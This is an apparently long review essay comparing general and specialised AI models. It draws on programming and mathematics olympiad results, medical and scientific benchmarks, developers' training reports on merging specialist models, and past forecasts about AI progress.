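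*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialised system that OpenAI entered in the International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI built it by giving o1, a general reasoning model, further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, as well as programs that generated random test inputs. The procedure ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs, since correct programs usually land in the same group, while incorrect ones often fail in different ways. It then ranked the groups, using test results and a learned estimate of quality, and submitted programs from the best ones. The engineers had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads.

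The system scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure did not include enough of them in the 50 submissions.

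OpenAI later tried the same problems with o3, a newer reasoning model, and a much simpler method. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write, scoring 395.64 points. During RL, o3 had learned to test its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one. This replaced some of the testing that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

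OpenAI also estimated how each system would rank on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. The chance that a contestant with rating R<sub>A</sub> finishes ahead of one with rating R<sub>B</sub> is approximately

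$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The extra reinforcement learning on programming added 134 rating points, which gives o1-ioi about a 68% chance of beating o1. The selection procedure added another 407, mostly from the simple rule of rejecting programs that failed the public tests. o3 scored 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system, which gives o3 about a 95% chance of beating it.

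The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi shows that a newer model with little hand-designed help can beat an older one with a lot of it. It leaves open whether specialisation was still useful, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1 and reports no test of o3 with o1-ioi's selection procedure. o3 also did far better than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, so its improvement extended beyond contests. But these problems still test only programming, and OpenAI gives no comparable result for o1-ioi.

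### NVIDIA's olympiad systems

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) suggests that specialised procedures can still help a great deal. The paper uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with its weights unchanged, in a scaffold called GenCluster. The model wrote 5,000 programs per subtask, and GenCluster grouped them by output, as OpenAI had done. GenCluster then ran a tournament in which the model compared programs from different groups and chose the better of each pair.

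On the 2025 olympiad problems, GenCluster scored 446.75 points within the 50-submission limit, above the gold threshold of 438.3. Choosing programs at random scored 300.10, and submitting those with the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule that worked for o3, scored 277.36. Such a simple rule may be enough only for a model that often writes correct programs. GenCluster also needs a strong model, since it can only choose from what the model writes. Three other open models would have missed gold even with 5,000 programs per subtask and no limit on submissions.

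Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised the models themselves. They fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's general models, Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion), to imitate solutions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model, had written for contest problems. They then trained Nano further with RL. The specialised versions have "CC" in their names. The table shows each model's score, in per cent, on a single attempt. The ICPC is a contest for university teams, LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of contest problems, and GLM-5.2 is a Chinese general model.

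| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Specialisation more than doubled Nano's score on the IOI problems, taking it past the unspecialised Ultra, although Nano uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time and Ultra uses 55 billion. Ultra gained much less. Ficek and colleagues attribute this to its stronger starting point, but it also had far less added training, with one pass over about 478,000 examples compared with Nano's three passes over 1.2 million. GLM-5.2 beat both specialised models on every test. On this evidence, specialisation is a way to make a small model good at one thing with little compute, but a strong enough general model can still be better.

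Repeated attempts raised the scores much further. In each round of a procedure called GenCorrect, the model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used the resulting subtask scores to improve its next attempts. After five rounds, Nano-CC averaged 468 points on IOI 2025 and Ultra-CC averaged 502, both above the gold threshold.

The team then prepared a version of Ultra-CC for the 2026 olympiad. This time GLM-5.2 wrote the training examples, and the final round used 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. The system ran during the contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27. The run used up to 760 graphics processors, and the organisers did not supervise it.

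The final adjustments to the procedure may have contributed little. In five later runs, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 points, and the live score fell within the range of those runs (495.0 to 545.8). The standard version was also a procedure for programming contests and ran on a model specialised for them, although Ficek and colleagues call it general.

It is also unclear how much the fine-tuning mattered. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% on single attempts at the 2025 problems, while the version of Ultra that learned from it scored 59.4%. The main results for GenCorrect cover only NVIDIA's specialised models, so GLM-5.2 might have done just as well with the same procedure and no fine-tuning. Testing GLM-5.2 this way would separate the value of specialising the model from that of specialising the scaffold.

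### Mathematics: from formal systems to Gemini

The best AI results in mathematics olympiads came first from highly specialised systems and, within a year, from adapted general models. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems took two to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

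For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini with Deep Think, a mode that explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. The system worked from the original wording of the problems and wrote ordinary mathematical proofs within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems for 35 points, enough for gold. IMO coordinators marked the proofs but did not review the system or how DeepMind ran it.

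This was a general model that DeepMind had prepared specially for mathematics. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the preparation included extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. DeepMind also gave the model access to a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach IMO questions. Luong and Lockhart give no score without these additions, so it is unknown how much the additions helped. They could have determined whether the model reached gold, since its 35 points exactly met the threshold.

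An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 points in 2025, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked its proofs. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), two members of the team, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, said they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. These included grading long answers that have no single number to check and letting the model think for hours rather than minutes. Hsu said that OpenAI was already applying this work to other subjects. The interview includes no results from those subjects, and a general method can still produce a model that is much better at mathematics than at anything else.

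DeepMind went from silver to gold by adapting Gemini, which could already read the problems and write proofs in English, rather than by broadening AlphaProof. This is the opposite of a narrow system becoming general. Formal systems are still useful because a computer can check a Lean proof automatically, while the 2025 proofs needed expert markers. DeepMind continues to develop them and expects future systems to combine formal and natural-language reasoning.

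In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known abroad for its social network RedNote), announced that their systems had scored the maximum 42 points on the Mathematical Olympiad problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers marked its solutions. Neither company has published enough to compare its system's size, computing costs or number of attempts with those of other systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

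Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported full marks for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the mathematics start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which entered its general model Kimi K3. However, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked these solutions, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out, and one of the systems was Anthropic's own. If the marking was right, the olympiad can no longer show whether general or specialised systems are better at mathematics, because both can get full marks.

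### Medical images and papers

Medicine allows closer comparisons because developers have published specialised versions of several general models. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that process both images and text. Most of the specialised models had a general counterpart from the same family, such as Gemma for Google's MedGemma.

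The researchers tested two kinds of task on images such as X-rays and photographs of the retina. In diagnosis, models distinguished diseased images from healthy ones. They were scored on the chance that they would rank a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 50% is no better than guessing. In visual question answering, models answered yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions about an image and were scored on accuracy. The table gives the general models' average lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the specialised models led. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

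| Comparison | Diagnosis | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both as released | −4 (P = 0.256) | −7 (P = 0.013) |
| General model adapted, specialised model as released | +18 (P = 0.005) | +9 (P = 0.005) |
| Both adapted, on types of image unfamiliar to the specialised model | +5 (P = 0.082) | +6 (P = 0.039) |

The specialised medical models, tested as released, answered questions about images significantly better than the general models did. Once adapted, the general models did significantly better on questions about unfamiliar types of image. Neither difference was significant for diagnosis. Medical training therefore seems to help with questions about images, but the advantage may not carry over to types of image that the training left out.

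The middle row shows the largest gap but is the least fair comparison, because only the general models were trained on the task. It is still useful to a hospital choosing between using a ready-made medical model and adapting a general one. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, adaptation raised the general models' average diagnostic score from 50.4% to 84.5%, close to the best specialised model's score. But CheXpert's official training set has 223,414 images, and many hospitals would have far fewer.

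Zhong and colleagues adapted the models for diagnosis without changing the models' weights, training only a simple classifier on the numerical descriptions the models produced of the images. Much of the information needed for diagnosis must already have been in those descriptions, even though the models were not built for medicine. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out breadth a model already has.

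Zhong and colleagues tested two scaffolds in which several copies of a model discussed a question before answering. General and specialised models benefited about equally, and the gains were small. Some older models got worse, losing track of the discussion or inventing parts of their reasoning.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of specialisation. The paired models were small, and a few pairs differed in size. One specialised diagnostic model, MedSigLIP, has over four times as many parameters as its general counterpart. The researchers also could not rule out that some models had seen the test images in pretraining.

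A study of text models found a similar pattern in pairs of specialised and general models of equal size. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) used 534 questions from exams in which French medical students assess research papers. Many questions have several correct options, and a model had to choose exactly the right set. MedGemma with 27 billion parameters got 28% right, compared with 27% for the Gemma model it came from. A medical model based on Qwen3-8B got 13%, compared with 19% for Qwen3-8B, the only significant difference among the pairs.

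Qwen3-8B's score rose from 19% to 35% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, a larger gain than any of the models got from medical specialisation. These exams test whether students can judge a study's design and statistics, which fine-tuning on medical questions may not teach.

### Scientific models

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence, such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four specialised in science averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

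Han and colleagues caution that the groups also differed in size, training and settings. All four specialised models came from one family, Intern, so their average may reflect one developer's methods rather than specialisation in general. The questions also tend to reward careful reading of images, which a model could get wrong even if it knew a lot of chemistry. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average when the researchers removed the images, and misreading figures was the most common type of error.

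The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used its Intern-S1-Pro, one of the four, as the general model in a comparison. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and was trained on a mix of general data and more than 100 scientific tasks. The laboratory's report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), compares it with Biology-Instruction, a model built for tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. The laboratory says both models trained on the same underlying biological data, which it rewrote in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro.

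Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than Biology-Instruction on 17 of the 21 tasks and averaged 52.45 to Biology-Instruction's 39.24. The biggest gap was in predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and Biology-Instruction scored 2.57. A score that low suggests that Biology-Instruction had barely learned the task, which makes it a weak baseline there. Without that task, Intern-S1-Pro's average lead falls from about 13 points to 10.

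The laboratory concludes that general and specialised abilities strengthen each other. Its result is consistent with that, but Intern-S1-Pro was also larger, and the rewritten data may have been easier to learn from. A fairer test would train two models of equal size on the same biological data and add the general data to only one of them.

Biology-Instruction did better on four tasks. It scored 63.09 to 34.50 at identifying families of non-coding RNA and 74.26 to 58.51 at predicting which RNA molecules and proteins interact. Both scores were close to zero for predicting interactions between certain stretches of DNA. Even a much larger model trained on the same data did not learn every specialised skill equally well.

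General models without this training scored much lower than the smaller, specialised Biology-Instruction on the same biological tasks: Gemini 3 Pro averaged 12.0 and GPT-5.2 averaged 10.2. The gap probably reflects Biology-Instruction's training on these tasks as much as its ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same kind of advantage when they compared newer and older language models. On microscopy questions, which are closer to ordinary image reading, Gemini 3 Pro beat Intern-S1-Pro by 69.0 to 63.3.

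The form of the data also matters. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for processing signals that change over time, such as heart recordings and animal calls. It beat four other models on all nine signal tasks the laboratory reports, sometimes by more than 50 points. The other models had to process the signals as text or pictures, which can lose detail. But several were small or fairly old, so the comparison may overstate the advantage over current general models.

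### Protein and weather models as tools

Specialised systems have their clearest advantage where the answer is hard to write as text. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind's GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to produce a ten-day forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has made routine forecasts with its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

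GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points, roughly 236 million numbers per step. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need about 27 days to write one step, even if it could predict every number correctly. For this kind of work, it makes more sense for a general model to call a specialised one than to imitate it.

Suppose a biologist asks a general model whether a mutation is likely to damage an enzyme. The model could look up the enzyme's sequence, apply the mutation, run AlphaFold on both versions and compare the structures. But AlphaFold is a poor guide to this question, because it may predict almost the same structure for both versions even if the real mutated protein would fail to fold. A model that chose its tools well would look for experimental evidence or use a tool designed to predict the effects of mutations.

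When a general model uses AlphaFold as a tool, AlphaFold performs one step accurately, while the general model parses the question, chooses the tool and interprets the result. The combined system can answer more questions than either part alone, but AlphaFold itself has not become more general, just as a Go program does not when it is connected to a chatbot.

Han and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well general models use such tools, although the models had only web search and a code interpreter, not specialised scientific models. All eleven models tested scored higher with tools. The best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%, but Qwen3.8 Flash, a weaker model, improved from 36.6% to 45.5%. Part of the difference may come from changes in the testing setup.

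Tools also introduced errors. Han and colleagues found that tool use corrected 706 answers but made 247 answers wrong that the model had got right without tools. In nearly half of these 247, the model failed to combine the tool's output properly with the original evidence. In a quarter it took the wrong action, and in most of the rest it misread what it found or kept going for too long. A more accurate protein or weather model would not prevent these mistakes.

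When a general model calls a specialised tool, the result can depend heavily on how well the model uses it, as a calculation with invented figures shows. If the tool is right 95% of the time and the model uses it properly 75% of the time, both will happen in about 71% of cases, assuming the two are independent. Improving the tool to 99% would raise this only to about 74%, while improving the model's use of it to 90% would raise it to about 86%.

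## Developers' accounts of how they train general models

Developers of general models also rely on specialised ones, but mostly during training. Several recent technical reports describe much the same process, in which the developer pretrains one model on broad data, trains separate copies to excel at different kinds of work, and then combines what the copies have learned in a single model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026), one of the most detailed accounts, describes a reasoning model that has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time. Microsoft trained the model from scratch, without imitating other companies' models.

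### Choosing the broad data

Microsoft AI pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, of which 54.6% were code and 21.2% were science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The remaining 24% or so, which included general web text and books, still came to about 7 trillion tokens, nearly half as much text as Meta used for all of Llama 3.

The developers chose the mix of training data to reflect what they wanted the model to do well. They compared candidate mixes by training smaller models on them and measuring how well each model predicted unseen text. Code counted for half of the overall score, STEM and mathematics for 35%, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%.

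The next stage was mid-training, in which the model still learns by predicting text, but from a smaller and better selection. Microsoft AI used 3.55 trillion tokens from the same sources, of which 55% were code, 35% STEM and mathematics, and 10% everything else. This stage was meant to prepare the model for RL on reasoning problems.

An experiment with an earlier generation of the model suggests that variety in training data matters more as models grow. Microsoft AI trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the data mix, which was heavy in STEM for one and in code for the other. The STEM-heavy model was better at predicting unseen STEM text early on, as smaller models had suggested, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive STEM text, which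 made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. This is plausible, though the extra code may also have helped.

Relevant data still mattered. Among smaller models trained on different mixes of data, those trained on more mathematics, STEM web pages and PDFs predicted graduate-level physics better. More code did not help, and general web text made little difference. But these are correlations among small models, and the 23-billion-parameter experiment shows that such results can reverse at a larger scale.

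Microsoft AI also found that data meant to improve coding sometimes raised scores on obscure general knowledge. The developers attribute this not to real transfer but to leaked test questions, which are common on GitHub, the website where programmers share code.

### Three specialists from one model

By the end of mid-training, the model had not seen examples of long written reasoning. The developers began reinforcement learning with a prompt that told the model to reason before answering, then improved its attempts over thousands of training steps.

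The developers also chose problems that the model could already solve some of the time. The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and they discarded the problem if fewer than 5% of the attempts (in practice, none) or more than 80% succeeded. The model then attempted each remaining problem 128 times, and they kept those with a success rate between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model solved once in a hundred attempts would almost never qualify.

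Microsoft AI used this method to train three specialists separately, so that different teams could work at the same time. The STEM specialist trained on millions of questions with checkable answers, taken from textbooks, competitions and other sources, and on about 160,000 programming-contest problems. The agentic specialist learned to use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing real software or operating a simulated booking system. The third specialist learned to be helpful and safe. Its rewards came from a model of human preferences, AI judges and automatic checks, and an unsafe answer got the lowest reward however well written it was.

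The developers also trained the agentic specialist on STEM and contest problems. They report, without giving figures, that these problems stabilised its training and improved its software engineering and tool use, while the agentic tasks had no effect on its STEM performance. This finding resembles the one-way transfer in some of the controlled experiments on single subjects.

The final model scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.1% for GPT-5.4. Its score may also reflect some transfer, since the developers had not built training environments for this kind of command-line work. But the model had learned to run commands while repairing software, so the benchmark's tasks were not very different from its training tasks.

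### Merging the specialists

Developers usually combine specialist models by distillation, which trains a single model to imitate them. That model is normally as large as the specialists, unlike the distilled networks of Michaud and colleagues.

Microsoft AI collected answers from all three specialists and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a single model to imitate them. The table shows the percentage each subject contributed.

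| Subject | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and coding | 56 | 89 |
| Agentic tasks | 11 | 9 |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33 | 2 |

The two columns differ because solutions to STEM problems are long. The developers found it important to balance the number of examples, and they report that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety.

A short final round of RL improved safety and style and made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. The developers had to keep some STEM and coding problems in this round because performance on complex reasoning slowly declined without them.

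The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 95.6% and 79.6% for Sonnet 4.6. One model can evidently do both mathematics and software engineering well. However, the main text of the report does not compare the merged model with its three specialists, each of which might have scored higher in its own subject.

### DeepSeek's two methods

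DeepSeek has published more about how a general model compares with the specialists used to train it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialists in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek trained each specialist from the same base model with reinforcement learning (RL), then used it to write training examples for the final model. DeepSeek reports, without giving figures, that models trained on these examples performed "only marginally below" the specialists and that further RL effectively closed the gap.

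That last stage was mixed RL, which covered reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together. DeepSeek preferred this to training on them one after another because a model can forget earlier subjects as it learns later ones. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a much smaller model, describes a drawback of each option. Training on everything at once can pull the model in conflicting directions, and training in sequence can make the result depend on the order. Training specialists separately avoids both problems, but developers then have to merge them.

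For its next generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced mixed RL with on-policy distillation. It first trained more than ten specialists, each by SFT and then RL. The student then wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist supplied the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Training brought the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's by reducing

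$$L = \sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

where π is the student, π<sub>i</sub> is specialist i, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight given to that specialist. The divergence D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student gives two possible next words 50% each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. It falls to zero when the two agree.

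Unlike ordinary imitation, on-policy distillation gives the student corrections on its own mistakes. For example, the student might make an algebra error in the third line of a solution. A specialist's written solutions would rarely contain that error, so imitating them would not teach the student how to continue after it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for using on-policy distillation to merge twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar merger of seven.

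DeepSeek says its new method largely avoids the performance loss that often occurs with mixed RL. In its previous report, it had praised mixed RL for balancing performance across domains. Both statements could be true, but the change is a reason to be cautious about developers' assessments of their current methods.

### Merged models and their specialists

*MOPD* (2026) tested on-policy distillation on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, using specialist teachers for mathematics, coding, software engineering, following instructions and tool use. The merged model matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks.

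*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that started with four specialists made from Qwen3-4B-Base. On-policy distillation soon brought a single model close to the specialists' average score, but the model then stopped improving. A model trained with a modified method averaged 58.8, compared with 44.7 for the specialists, and beat each specialist at its own task. Ordinary RL on all four tasks at once reached an average of 47.7 without the specialists.

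The modified method also used rewards from the tasks themselves, so some of its advantage may come from extra practice rather than from combining the specialists. Still, the result is evidence that one model can cover several subjects without giving up some skill in each, at least at this size and on these tasks.

### Breadth from many narrow efforts

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress is more piecemeal than people realise. Training on the public web gave language models much of their breadth, but developers have now used nearly all the open information there. To improve a model at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, they may have to find or generate a lot of data, clean it, remove duplicates and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated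 environments for it to practise in. People learn a wider range of things from much less practice.

Developers' technical reports describe a lot of work on particular skills and behaviours. Microsoft AI began with 102 million proposed changes to public software projects and selected 4.87 million that looked suitable as training tasks. An AI agent built working environments for 2.08 million of these, and 265,617 remained after further checks. These tasks were for one part of one specialist model's training. Microsoft AI also generated more than 130,000 tool-use tasks and wrote a style guide that covers when the model may use emojis. DeepSeek built about 85,000 agentic tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, more than half of them for search.

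On this reading, a general model is a large collection of separately taught skills, like Drexler's collection of services but held in one set of weights. It would seem general to users because developers had prepared it for most of what users ask. It should then do noticeably worse at work that no developer had thought to cover. Reasoning ability faded during Microsoft's final round of RL, which fits this view because a single general skill would presumably need less training in each subject to maintain.

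### A shared base that makes narrow efforts work

The same reports also support a different reading, that narrow training succeeds only because it starts from a broad model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes this argument about an earlier reasoning model. Its base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of varied text and could already produce plausible solutions, so RL could reinforce the good ones. Microsoft's rule for choosing problems also relies on what the model can already do, as does a step in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, where DeepSeek kept a generated agentic task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts.

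A common base also helps with merging. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) attributes the success of its merger to the student already having basic abilities in every target domain, so that its answers were not too different from the specialists'. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains that a teacher's corrections are harder for the student to use when the two favour different next words at the same point in an answer.

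*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) compares five models, each specialized in a different domain of tasks that combine images and text. Each performed best in its own domain and worse than the other specialists elsewhere. The two strongest overall, one for reading documents and one for operating computer screens, had started from models fine-tuned on several domains. The other three were trained only on their own domains. Starting from a more broadly trained model may have helped, but the specialists also differed in other ways.

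MAI-Thinking-1 also shows some competence outside its specialists' subjects. None of the three specialists focused on medicine, yet the model scored 43% on MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge, compared with 49% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of its medical knowledge probably came from pretraining, though the later training data could have included medical questions.

The evidence favours a combination of the two readings. Broad pretraining gives a model a usable start on many kinds of task, and targeted work largely determines how good it becomes at each. Mixing STEM problems into agentic training shows that targeted work can also help with related tasks. But every specialist whose training these reports describe began as a broadly pretrained model, so merging them is no evidence that developers could build a general system out of narrow ones. To test that, a developer would have to merge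 models that had each been pretrained on a single subject.

### What developers leave out

Even detailed technical reports leave things out. Microsoft AI withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot check for hidden overlap with the tests. Developers themselves may not know everything their data contain. DeepSeek found that web pages used to train the base model of *DeepSeek-R1* contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model may have learned indirectly from those models.

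Developers also have a commercial interest in making their models look good, and few outsiders have the computing power to check their larger experiments. Microsoft's pretraining run alone used about 8,000 graphics processors. The developers of the strongest closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish much less about their training data and the order of their training stages. They may train and merge specialists in the same way, but the reports from Microsoft and DeepSeek cannot show whether they do.

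## Expert judgements and forecasts

Researchers disagree about whether a general model is a collection of separately taught skills or has a shared ability that training can build on, and their forecasts differ accordingly. Such opinions are weaker evidence than experiments, especially when the forecaster runs a company that depends on a particular answer. But events can prove forecasts with dates and numbers wrong, and a few from 2023 and 2024 are old enough to judge at least in part.

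### Aschenbrenner's forecast and its record

Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast relied on both larger models and unhobbling. He expected effective compute, which accounts for more efficient algorithms as well as bigger training runs, to grow about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He also expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote co-workers that could complete projects that take a person weeks. He thought this would probably require a better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better".

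The table shows other gains that Situational Awareness reports, besides Devin's result on SWE-bench.

| Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| RL from human feedback | People liked a small model's answers as much as those of an untreated model over 100 times larger |
| Chain of thought | Worth more than 10 times the compute on mathematics and reasoning |
| Simple scaffold | GPT-3.5 with a scaffold beat GPT-4 without one on HumanEval |
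| Later fine-tuning of GPT-4 | From about 50% to 72% on MATH, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA |

The first gain is in what people liked and may not reflect any new skill. A comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more informative because the base model stayed the same. GPT-4 completed 5% of METR's agentic tasks as a base model and 20% with the fine-tuning it had at release. By mid-2024, better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds had raised this to nearly 40%.

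Aschenbrenner also named three changes still to come. Longer thinking has been the clearest success of the three. He estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning. At 100 tokens a minute, that is equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. Extrapolating from Jones's work on Hex, he suggested that 10,000 times more thinking might help as much as roughly 1,000 times more pretraining.

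Models can now work through millions of tokens, but they accomplish less with them than his conversion implies. With a budget of 50 million tokens, the newest models in AISI's cybersecurity tests could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours. At 100 tokens a minute, 14 hours of work corresponds to 84,000 tokens, and 50 million tokens to about four years of full-time work. The comparison is rough because the budget also counts text that the model reads, and a model may finish without using the full budget.

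The second change was computer use, which Aschenbrenner expected to arrive "in one fell swoop" once models could handle images as well as text. Models can now operate computers, but developers have built many simulated environments to train them in particular programs. This looks more like teaching models a skill than bringing out one they already had.

Progress on the third change, which he called onboarding, is less obvious. He compared GPT-4 to a clever employee five minutes into a new job, who has not read the company's documents or talked to the team. A model that can read very long texts can take in the documents, but employees also learn by doing the work. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, saved notes and programs helped a model with rules it had seen before, but did not measurably help with new ones.

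Aschenbrenner's main forecast, that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027, is not yet due. He acknowledged that developers might run out of data, or that unhobbling might produce only expert chatbots. The forecast could therefore fail for several reasons. Models that had all three improvements and still could not do the work would be more direct evidence against his view of unhobbling.

### Whether unhobbling adds general abilities

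Critics objected at the time that Aschenbrenner was counting improvements that did not lead towards general intelligence. Image generators, for example, had become much better at making images without getting any closer to learning and planning in new situations. On this view, chain of thought and scaffolds make a language model more useful but do not supply the abilities it lacks. The critics also saw no reason to measure these improvements in factors of ten or to expect them to continue at the same rate.

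The objection is right that a system can be useful without being general. Davidson and colleagues similarly warned that many additions help in only one domain. But GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games, which require some learning and planning, makes it harder to argue that language models cannot acquire these abilities. This success doesn't show that unhobbling produced them, since Astra also differs from GPT-4 in its pretraining.

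A 2023 forecast in Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI, better separates the effect of scale from that of "schlep", its word for the laborious work of prompting, fine-tuning, adding tools and building products. The blog said that scale had been by far the biggest source of progress until then, but that it would not be surprising if schlep alone made systems based on GPT-4-level models much more useful within five years. METR's results for GPT-4 give this forecast some support. A fuller test would apply the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods of 2028 to a model with GPT-4's pretraining.

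The blog also argued that scale and schlep reinforce each other, because chain of thought works only on large enough models and helps the largest ones most. Later evidence broadly supports this. Newer models generally gained more from AISI's large token budgets, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from revising its scaffold than a weaker model did.

### A forecast that separated scaling from scaffolds

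*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, published in June 2024, asked whether language models had a weakness that would undermine Aschenbrenner's forecast. It defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in novel situations. Models seemed to lack this ability when they had to rearrange coloured blocks, schedule meetings or solve ARC puzzles. They might have succeeded elsewhere only because their training data contained many similar problems.

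A harder version of the block problems replaced the usual words with unrelated ones, so that models could not rely on familiar wording. Even the largest models solved almost none of these problems. According to the essay, however, some replacements ran counter to normal English usage, and the most heavily disguised problems would have baffled people too.

One possible explanation was unreliability, since a model with a 5% chance of error at each step will fail a 15-step task more often than not. If that were the only problem, larger and more reliable models should solve it. If the weakness was more fundamental, tools might compensate for it. A system in which GPT-4o wrote Python programs had already done well on ARC, but early agent scaffolds such as AutoGPT had been disappointing.

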